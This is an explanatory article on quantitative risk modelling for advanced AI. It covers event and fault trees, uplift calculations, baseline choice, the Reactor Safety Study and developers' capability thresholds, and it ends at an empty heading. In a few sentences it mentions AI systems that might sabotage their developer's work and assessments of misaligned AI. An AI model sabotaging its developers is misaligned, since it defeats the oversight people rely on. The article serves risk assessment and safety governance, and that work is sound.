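# Quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI: estimating harm step by step

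## Risk, harm pathways and the tools for estimating them

Quantitative risk modelling means estimating numerically how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Engineers have used it for decades on nuclear reactors and aircraft. Researchers now apply it to advanced AI systems, chiefly because they worry that these systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The analyst divides the route to a harm into steps, estimates a probability for each and combines the estimates. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling by "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and specialists do not yet agree on what they are, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

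Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of possible harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean as an example. Someone crossing it in a rowboat runs a much greater risk than someone crossing it in a liner, though the hazard is the same.

With AI, the hazard is often a capability. Suppose an AI system can write emails that pass for messages from a hospital's IT department. This capability does no harm by itself, but a criminal group could use the emails to trick an employee out of a password, move from the employee's account to the servers that hold patient records, encrypt the records and demand a ransom. If the hospital's backups then fail, the records are lost. The chain of events from the capability to the lost records is the harm pathway, and the resulting cancelled operations and recovery costs are the harm.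 A scenario is a harm pathway with a stated actor, target and method, and a step is an event within it to which an analyst can give a probability.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) emphasise this distinction because most published estimates of AI risk measure only capabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper from the organisation SaferAI, they argue that a test score should be one input to a risk model, because it doesn't show who would attack, whom they would attack, or how.

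### Risk as a list of outcomes

Kaplan and Garrick defined risk through three questions, and analysts such as Paté-Cornell (2025) still build on their definition. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list of outcomes. Each line is a triplet made up of a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

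R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For one email campaign against the hospital, the list might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Probability | Harm (thousands of dollars) | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employee gives up a password | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Attackers get in but do not reach the records | 0.18 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Attackers encrypt the records, backups work | 0.09 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
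| Attackers encrypt the records, backups fail | 0.03 | 10,000 | 0.03 |

The expected harm is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability. Here it is 399,000 dollars per campaign, or about 800,000 dollars a year if the group mounts two campaigns a year. Many engineers call this number the "risk", and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* also records this usage.

Kaplan and Garrick found it misleading to equate risk with expected harm. A guaranteed loss of 399,000 dollars would have the same expected harm as the hospital's list, where three quarters of the total comes from the rarest outcome. They preferred to show the last column as a curve, with the amount of damage along one axis and the probability of at least that much damage along the other. They asked for a family of curves, since the analyst is also unsure of the frequencies behind any single curve. Expected harm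 is still convenient, because an analyst can state uplift, the change that an AI system makes, by subtracting one expected harm from another.

No list of risk scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added an entry for everything the analyst has not thought of and gave it its own probability. Nothing covered by that entry has happened yet, because anything that had would already be listed separately. This is some evidence about the entry's probability after decades of operating experience, but very little for an AI system released last month.

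The probabilities also need a meaning when there is no record of past events to count. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They illustrated degrees of belief with a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, and they described probability as "the science of handling the lack of data". For AI, deciding whether anyone else should rely on the resulting numbers is harder than giving them a meaning.

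### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree is one way to produce a list like the hospital's. The analyst starts with an event, here the arrival of the emails, and works forward, splitting the path at each step into success and failure. Suppose the attackers get a password with probability 0.3. If they do, they reach and encrypt the records with probability 0.4, and if that happens, the backups fail with probability 0.25.

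To see why these numbers multiply, imagine 1,000 such campaigns. The attackers get a password in 300 of them. In 40 per cent of those 300, or 120, they encrypt the records, and in a quarter of those 120, or 30, the backups fail as well. Thirty in 1,000 is 0.03, the same as 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25. For steps A, B and C that must all succeed, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

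Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The 0.25 is the chance that backups fail at a hospital where staff gave up a password and intruders got through the network. Such a hospital probably neglects its backups more than most. An analyst who instead used the failure rate for all hospitals, say 0.1, would get 0.012, less than half the right answer. This mistake is easy to make because published rates usually describe the general case.

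A fault tree works backwards from the harm, which engineers call the top event. The analyst asks what must happen for the harm to occur, then asks the same about each answer. The causes are joined by AND gates, which require every cause below them to occur, and OR gates, which require at least one. In the hospital example, the top event sits above an AND gate with three branches: the attackers get in, they encrypt the records, and the backups fail. "The attackers get in" sits above an OR gate because they could use phishing, buy a stolen password, or exploit a flaw in the hospital's software.

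Simply adding the probabilities of these alternatives would count some cases twice, since more than one route may work. It is easier to find the chance that they all fail. If the three routes work with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, independently of one another, all of them fail with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.504 = 0.496. In general:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

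The sign ∏ means "multiply together the terms for every i". When the routes are not independent, the formula still holds if each pᵢ is the probability that route i works given that all earlier routes on the list have failed. With all three routes, the probability of the top event rises from 0.03 to about 0.05, provided the later steps are equally likely whichever route the attackers took.

Even without numbers, analysts can use a fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The hospital's tree has three, one for each way in, and backup failure appears in all of them. Better backups would therefore help against all three, while a better email filter would help against only one. Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts of complex systems usually combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the sequence and fault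 trees for the chance that each safeguard fails.

### Where the numbers come from

Ideally, every probability would come from past incidents or realistic tests. Both are scarce for AI, so analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people who know the field. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Organisers may first train the experts in calibration, so that events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. They also try to recruit a varied panel, hoping that individual biases will partly cancel out. One common bias is to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, such as a failure recently in the news.

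Experts are rarely confident in a single probability, so Monte Carlo simulation uses ranges instead. Suppose they estimate the probabilities of the three steps at the hospital as 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.1 to 0.4. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The products can fall anywhere from 0.002 to 0.12, a sixtyfold spread, and the simulation shows how often they land in each part of it. Touzet and colleagues present the technique as a way to compensate for scarce data. This slightly overstates its value, because the simulation calculates what the experts' ranges imply without adding to what the experts knew.

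A Bayesian network is useful when a single chain is too simple. It is a diagram of variables in which arrows show direct dependence and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities. For example, a variable for the quality of the hospital's security could have arrows to both the password step and the backup step, making the link between them explicit. If a test then shows that staff fall for AI-written emails more often than the analyst had assumed, the analyst can update the other variables too, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Jackson and colleagues say the technique's two main advantages are that it makes the causal structure explicit and lets analysts combine evidence, but they warn that networks become hard to compute and fill in as they grow. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables, for instance, needs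 32 conditional probabilities.

### The Reactor Safety Study

This approach entered public policy through nuclear power. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, published an estimate of what the worst accident at a civilian reactor would do. The consequences were alarming, and the commission had no sound way to estimate how likely they were. *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US nuclear regulator, recounts that some experts refused to give a probability (Bartel, 2016). In the 1960s a contractor produced estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁶ accidents a year, or one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

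In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees, a technique from the aerospace industry. Congress had transferred regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the time his team of more than fifty finished, and the NRC published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). No commercial reactor had ever melted down, so the team could not estimate the frequency of meltdowns from past cases. Instead, it analysed two reactors in detail, using failure records for components where it had them and engineers' judgment where it didn't, and combined the figures through event trees and fault trees. The executive summary compared the resulting risk with the dangers of air travel and hurricanes, and reactors looked very safe by comparison.

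Critics attacked the study's calculations and reassuring tone, and after complaints from Congress the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated margins of error, a factor of five, were too narrow.

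One of the reviewers' examples concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If each fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, they fail together once in a million. The team used the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compared their review with the electricity industry's own critique, concluded that the study's totals could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were more probably too pessimistic.

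Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, especially to judge which accident sequences matter most. The NRC (1979) took the same position that January. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, which the operators' errors made worse. Most earlier safety work had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system. The study's headline number had been discredited by then, but the study had correctly identified small breaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Bartel notes that it had missed the exact sequence, in which operators switched off pumps they needed. The accident revived interest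 in the method, and by 1995 it was NRC policy to extend its use as far as the techniques and data allowed.

### From reactors to AI

Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment depends on knowing what a system does and how it is built, because analysts must be able to specify in advance how it can fail. A reactor, for example, does one job, and its engineers have drawings of every part. Users can give a general-purpose AI system whatever task they like, in settings its developers have never seen. Developers also train these systems on data instead of assembling them from components they understand, and they often cannot explain why a system produced one answer and not another.

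Much of AI risk modelling, moreover, is about deliberate attacks rather than accidental failures like a valve's. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its calculations, and Lewis and colleagues approved, on the ground that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers also learn, so a phisher can use the lessons of 100 failures on the 101st attempt. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent, with a fixed success rate, will underestimate the chance that one of them eventually works.

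Recorded failures are also scarcer for AI than they were for Rasmussen, who had no meltdowns to count but did have records for many of the parts. People who model AI risk have no catastrophes to count and only a short record of the individual steps, and a new system with different abilities may arrive before that record is long enough to use. Touzet and colleagues add that data are poor even for attacks without AI. Any estimate of what an AI system contributes has to start from those data.

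## How uplift is defined and calculated

Uplift is the change in a risk when an AI system is available. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

In the hospital example, criminals with AI-written emails destroy the patient records in 3 per cent of their campaigns. Suppose the same group wrote its own, clumsier emails and got a password with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, with nothing else changed. It would then destroy the records in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2 per cent, of campaigns, so the uplift is one percentage point. Many companies and researchers call this difference "marginal risk".

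The subtraction is easy, but it compares two versions of the world. An analyst can observe at most one of them and must always estimate the other.

### Uplift in expected harm

One probability is enough for a single campaign against a single hospital. Criminals attack many targets many times a year, so analysts usually work with expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected annual harm of a pathway as a product:

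E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from each success. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar, older method used in cybersecurity, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which divides risk into the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss.

The uplift for a pathway is the difference between two such products, with 1 marking the values with AI and 0 marking the baseline:

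ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Anterola and colleagues add up these differences across all pathways to get the total. When an attack needs several steps, P is a product of conditional probabilities, as in an event tree.

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups without AI each make 5 attempts a year at one kind of attack. An attempt has three steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million. A new AI system then doubles the middle step's probability of success to 0.4. It also saves the groups time, so they make 6 attempts each, and it draws in 10 new groups.

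| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 2 |
| Successes per year | 4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $8 million | $28.8 million | 3.6 |

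The uplift is $20.8 million a year, and expected harm is 3.6 times the baseline. Measuring only the probability of harm would miss most of this increase. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises by less than two percentage points, from 98 per cent without AI to almost 100 per cent with it.

The formula only works if N₁ and P₁ cover every attacker, including those who were active before the AI system arrived. In their own illustration, Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rate only to new attempts. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion in harm. They then assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.6, which adds $12 billion, while the original 50,000 attempts stay at 0.5. If the established gangs also used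 the AI system and reached 0.6, the formula would give an uplift of $32 billion.

A full comparison would also include defenders' use of AI, but Anterola and colleagues explicitly set this effect to zero. On their illustrative figures, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the worldwide cost of cybercrime. If defenders' AI cancelled half of the added harm from phishing and other mass attacks, the figure would fall to about $43 billion.

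### Efficacy, volume and the share of each factor

An AI system can make attacks more likely to succeed, or it can make them more numerous. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study of nine kinds of cyberattack, measure these effects separately, each as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ baseline probability of success

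volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, baseline)

In the example, the efficacy uplift is 2 and the volume uplift is 1.8. The harm per success stays the same, so expected harm rises by a factor of 2 × 1.8 = 3.6.

Attackers might also use AI to go after bigger or better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift. They found no simple equation for it, but some of it would appear as a higher h in the formula above. If the groups in the example switched to victims who lose $3 million each, expected harm would reach $43.2 million, or 5.4 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues leave this effect out of their main calculation by holding h fixed.

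It is natural to ask how much of the $20.8 million comes from each change, but in dollars the answer depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. Doubling the success rate first adds $8 million. Doubling it after the number of attempts has already risen to 180 adds $14.4 million. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 3.6 = ln 2 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.2

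1.281 = 0.693 + 0.405 + 0.182

Dividing each term by the total assigns about 54 per cent of the uplift to the success probability, 32 per cent to the number of actors and 14 per cent to the attempts each one makes. Murray and colleagues derive the same rule from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. When the factors multiply and the analyst works in logarithms, each factor's contribution is the same in every order.

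These shares do not measure how much of the uplift a safeguard would remove. A safeguard that removed the whole gain in success probability but left the extra attempts in place would reduce expected harm from $28.8 million to $14.4 million. That reduction is 69 per cent of the uplift, although the gain's share is only 54 per cent. Removing the extra attempts instead would eliminate 62 per cent. The two reductions add up to more than 100 per cent because each change increases the harm from the other, and removing either one also removes this joint harm. Comparing safeguards therefore requires recalculating the total with each one in place.

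Some factors can also fall when AI is available, for instance if an unreliable tool slows down a skilled group. Murray and colleagues handle this by dividing each logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values. If AI doubled the success rate and halved the number of attempts, the shares would be plus 50 and minus 50 per cent, even though expected harm would not have changed. The factors are also not independent in practice. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate may attract more attackers, in which case some of the volume uplift results from the efficacy uplift.

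### Differences, ratios and percentage points

The same result can sound alarming or trivial depending on how an analyst expresses it. In the example, the probability of success rises from 4 to 8 per cent, which is a difference of 4 percentage points, a ratio of 2, or an increase of 100 per cent. A reader who hears that AI "raises the chance of success by 4 per cent" can't tell whether the new figure is 8 per cent or 4.16 per cent.

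In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure for experiments with people. A ratio is easy to understand, and they argue that researchers can compare it across tasks scored in different ways because it has no units. But the comparison is less reliable when baseline success rates differ. An attacker who already succeeds half the time cannot have an efficacy uplift above 2, however good the AI system is. Someone whose success rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent has a ratio of only 1.1, though their failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten.

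The meaning of an uplift ratio also depends on what is measured. In Anthropic's uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, participants wrote laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that scores with Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times those of people without it, and that the ratio was 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just under a threshold of 2. Doubling the score of a protocol does not necessarily double the chance of producing a weapon.

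When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a useful warning that the system has given people an ability they did not have before. But small samples can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If people without AI have a 1 per cent chance of success, a group of 20 will contain no successes about 82 per cent of the time. One success among 20 people with AI would then make the ratio infinite, while the difference would be only 5 percentage points.

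Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer to set limits on absolute increases in risk, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is a good reason to use the absolute increase in expected harm when a regulator decides how much added risk to accept. However, any error in the baseline carries over into an absolute figure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their $68 billion uplift would be $14 billion at the bottom of that interval and $136 billion at the top. The ratio of harm with the uplift to harm without it stays at about 1.14, because both amounts scale with the baseline.

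Uplift in percentage points doesn't reflect how often people attack or how much damage each successful attack does. In the same illustration, there are 80 million phishing attempts a year, each causing $10,000 of damage if it succeeds, and 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale, each causing $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. Raising the success rate by two percentage points would add $16 billion of damage a year in the first case and $2.4 billion in the second.

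### When one step holds back the rest

Suppose the last step in the worked example succeeds with probability 0.01 instead of 0.4, perhaps because it requires rare laboratory skills. Without AI, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent. AI again doubles the middle step's probability of success, which raises the overall probability to 0.2 per cent. The same improvement therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to overall success, compared with 4 percentage points in the original example.

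The efficacy uplift is still 2, and if the attempts also rise from 100 to 180, expected harm is still 3.6 times the baseline. But it grows from $200,000 to $720,000, an uplift of $520,000 instead of $20.8 million. Even an AI system that made the middle step certain would raise overall success to only 0.5 per cent. An analyst who knew only the ratio could not detect this bottleneck.

Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological weapons. Language models help most with finding and combining information, while some of the later steps depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. A large gain in the informational steps may therefore raise the chance of completing the whole chain only slightly. They give two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may raise the probabilities of the difficult steps. In the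 example, an increase in the last step from 0.01 to 0.05 would multiply overall success by five. Second, attackers may have several ways to complete a step. If there are five independent routes and each works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 4.9 per cent, so counting only one route would understate the risk almost fivefold.

A small increase in probability can still be unacceptable if the harm is large enough. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points adds 1,000 expected deaths per attempt.

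### The choice of baseline

All these calculations need a description of the world without the AI system, and specialists disagree about what that world should contain. In the invented example, expected harm with one new model is $28.8 million a year. The numbers below show the model's uplift against four baselines.

| Baseline | Expected harm in that world | Uplift of the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
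| No AI | $8 million | $20.8 million | 3.6 |
| Today's web search | $10 million | $18.8 million | 2.9 |
| The developer's previous model | $24 million | $4.8 million | 1.2 |
| The best freely downloadable model | $26 million | $2.8 million | 1.1 |

Comparing risk against a no-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has added to it. Murray and colleagues use as their baseline a world where attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives novices against the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT. The cyberattack threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to a world "without generative AI".

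Experimenters more often use web search as the baseline, which is the usual comparison in studies of biological and cyber risks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vaccaro and colleagues want the group without AI to have search engines, documentation and other common tools, since withholding them would understate what people can do without AI and exaggerate the uplift. A web-search baseline used to be much the same as a no-AI baseline, but it no longer is unless experimenters block the AI-written answers that search engines now show.

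The case for comparing a new model with existing ones is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds little risk if it only matches what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If criminals can download an equally capable model with no restrictions, a company that restricts its own model takes on a burden and may protect nobody. But the framework adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users may later remove the model's safety training or fine-tune it for harmful work.

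Companies have begun to apply this argument to their rivals. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. A company can thus use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how strictly to safeguard it. For instance, OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

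A company that matches a less careful rival adds no risk only if certain conditions hold, and Williams and colleagues doubt that they usually do. For misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first condition fails if, for example, a criminal has heard only of the most famous chatbot. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, harm tends to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second unsafe product adds harm even if the first is just as unsafe. The company would also need to know its rival's capabilities and safeguards, many details of which are secret.

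A deeper problem is that measuring each company's uplift separately can miss harm that several companies cause together. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each mine's uplift over the other four is zero, even though the mines together caused the disease. Some courts would hold every owner liable. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger if companies count the systems they expect rivals to build, since each could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

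The baseline should depend on the decision. Judging whether one more release will change what attackers can do requires comparing the new model with the models they already have, while judging whether society should tolerate the risk that AI has created requires a comparison with a world without AI. Developers could report both figures with little extra work, since both use the same estimate for the new model. At a minimum, they should state which baseline they used, as Alaga and Chen (2025) recommend in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not do this consistently.

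### How small uplifts add up

If each new model is compared only with the one before it, a large increase in harm can look like a series of negligible ones. Suppose expected harm starts at $8 million a year and each of ten successive models raises it by 10 per cent. After the tenth, it is about $20.7 million, more than two and a half times the starting point. The largest single increase is $1.9 million, so all ten models would have met a rule that allowed each release to add at most $2 million.

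Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the fable of the frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns about baselines that shift over time. The *Intolerable Risk* recommendations reject shifting baselines for successive open-weight releases.

In principle, nothing needs to go missing. If R₀ is the original risk and R₁ to R₁₀ are the risks after each release, the ten differences add up exactly to the total:

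(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

This only helps if someone measures every difference accurately and adds them up. In practice, the models come from different companies that use different tests, and no one is responsible for adding up the differences. Measurement error makes things worse, because testers who can only detect increases of 20 per cent or more would report "no significant difference" ten times in a row. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids both problems, because by the third model the increase over the starting point would be 33 per cent, which the same testers could detect.

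### Estimating a world without AI

A fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate as the period it describes gets further in the past. Murray and colleagues built theirs from historical attack rates, incident reports and expert review. They note that most of the statistics covered roughly the previous two to three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. They cite GPT-4o as evidence that AI was of little use to attackers then, because in May 2024 it solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises.

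Using older data reduces this contamination but introduces other errors. Cybercrime changes quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. An analyst who compares today's attacks with those of several years ago may count such changes as part of the AI system's uplift.

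Newer data cause the opposite error. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of cybercrime losses from early 2026 as their "no-AI" baseline, though Murray and colleagues had already found examples of AI giving attackers meaningful help in 2025. The baseline therefore includes any harm AI had caused by then. In the worked example, if AI had already raised expected harm halfway, to $18.4 million, before the analyst collected the baseline data, the measured uplift would be $10.4 million, half the true figure.

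Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their historical frequency is effectively zero, as Anterola and colleagues observe. Nobody can look up how often a novice succeeds at a given step, with or without AI, so experts have to judge how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed. For loss of control, where the AI system itself is the source of the danger, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that there is no baseline in this sense.

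## The case for relying on capability thresholds, and what they leave out

AI developers have mostly used capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, to decide whether to release a model. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised added safeguards or a halt. This lets them decide without estimating uplift or predicting how many attacks will follow.

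### Why developers prefer tests to probabilities

A developer can test a model before release and repeat the test with different prompts, more time or the safeguards switched off. It can't control how many terrorists want a pathogen, and it may not know the number even roughly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

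A poor test result also provides evidence about every attacker at once. If a system can't help with a step even when skilled testers try to make it, the number of people who want to misuse it hardly matters. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work. It expects the first safety arguments about such systems to rest heavily on what the systems cannot do.

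This reasoning fails if the testers miss some of the model's ability. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its tests before October 2024 omitted basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. A model's abilities also depend on the tools that users connect to it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, so a laboratory result may not hold after release.

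The other argument for capability thresholds is that probabilities of rare harms are too uncertain to hold a company to. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its model's help. Suppose the company promised never to exceed that figure, and competent experts put the increase from its next model anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. The company could release the model and claim to have kept its promise, and nobody could prove otherwise. A promise tied to a test result should be harder to reinterpret.

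### If this capability, then these safeguards

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company defined capability levels and attached safeguards to each. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

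OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has "critical capability levels", which the company links to measures against misuse and model theft.

Two of the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons:

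| Threshold | What the AI system can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (CB-1), for known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, protect the model from theft |
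| Higher (CB-2), for novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat |

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The relevant experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

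The second half of the rule has become less strict. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

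Anthropic has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about risk, and a capability evaluation alone cannot establish it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses, for each kind of threat, the risk that remains after safeguards. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misaligned AI consists of claims graded in words such as "somewhat unlikely".

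### The biology judgements of 2026

In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the two biology thresholds. In November it released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not reached the higher threshold.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. Participants used the model in two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report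 so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

These weaknesses support Anthropic's decision, since a team with such an assistant would still need an expert to choose between designs. However, the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled from one model to the next, and it is unclear what figure would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked for this information, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

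An earlier model, Mythos 5, was a closer call. Anthropic placed it below the higher threshold but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A yes-or-no result shows only that the model fell below the threshold, and leaves out both Anthropic's uncertainty and the possible help to attackers.

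Capability thresholds need expert judgement too. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic's verdict depended on labour-intensive exercises with people. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than May 2026. In February, Anthropic had said that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

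### Using risk estimates to set the thresholds

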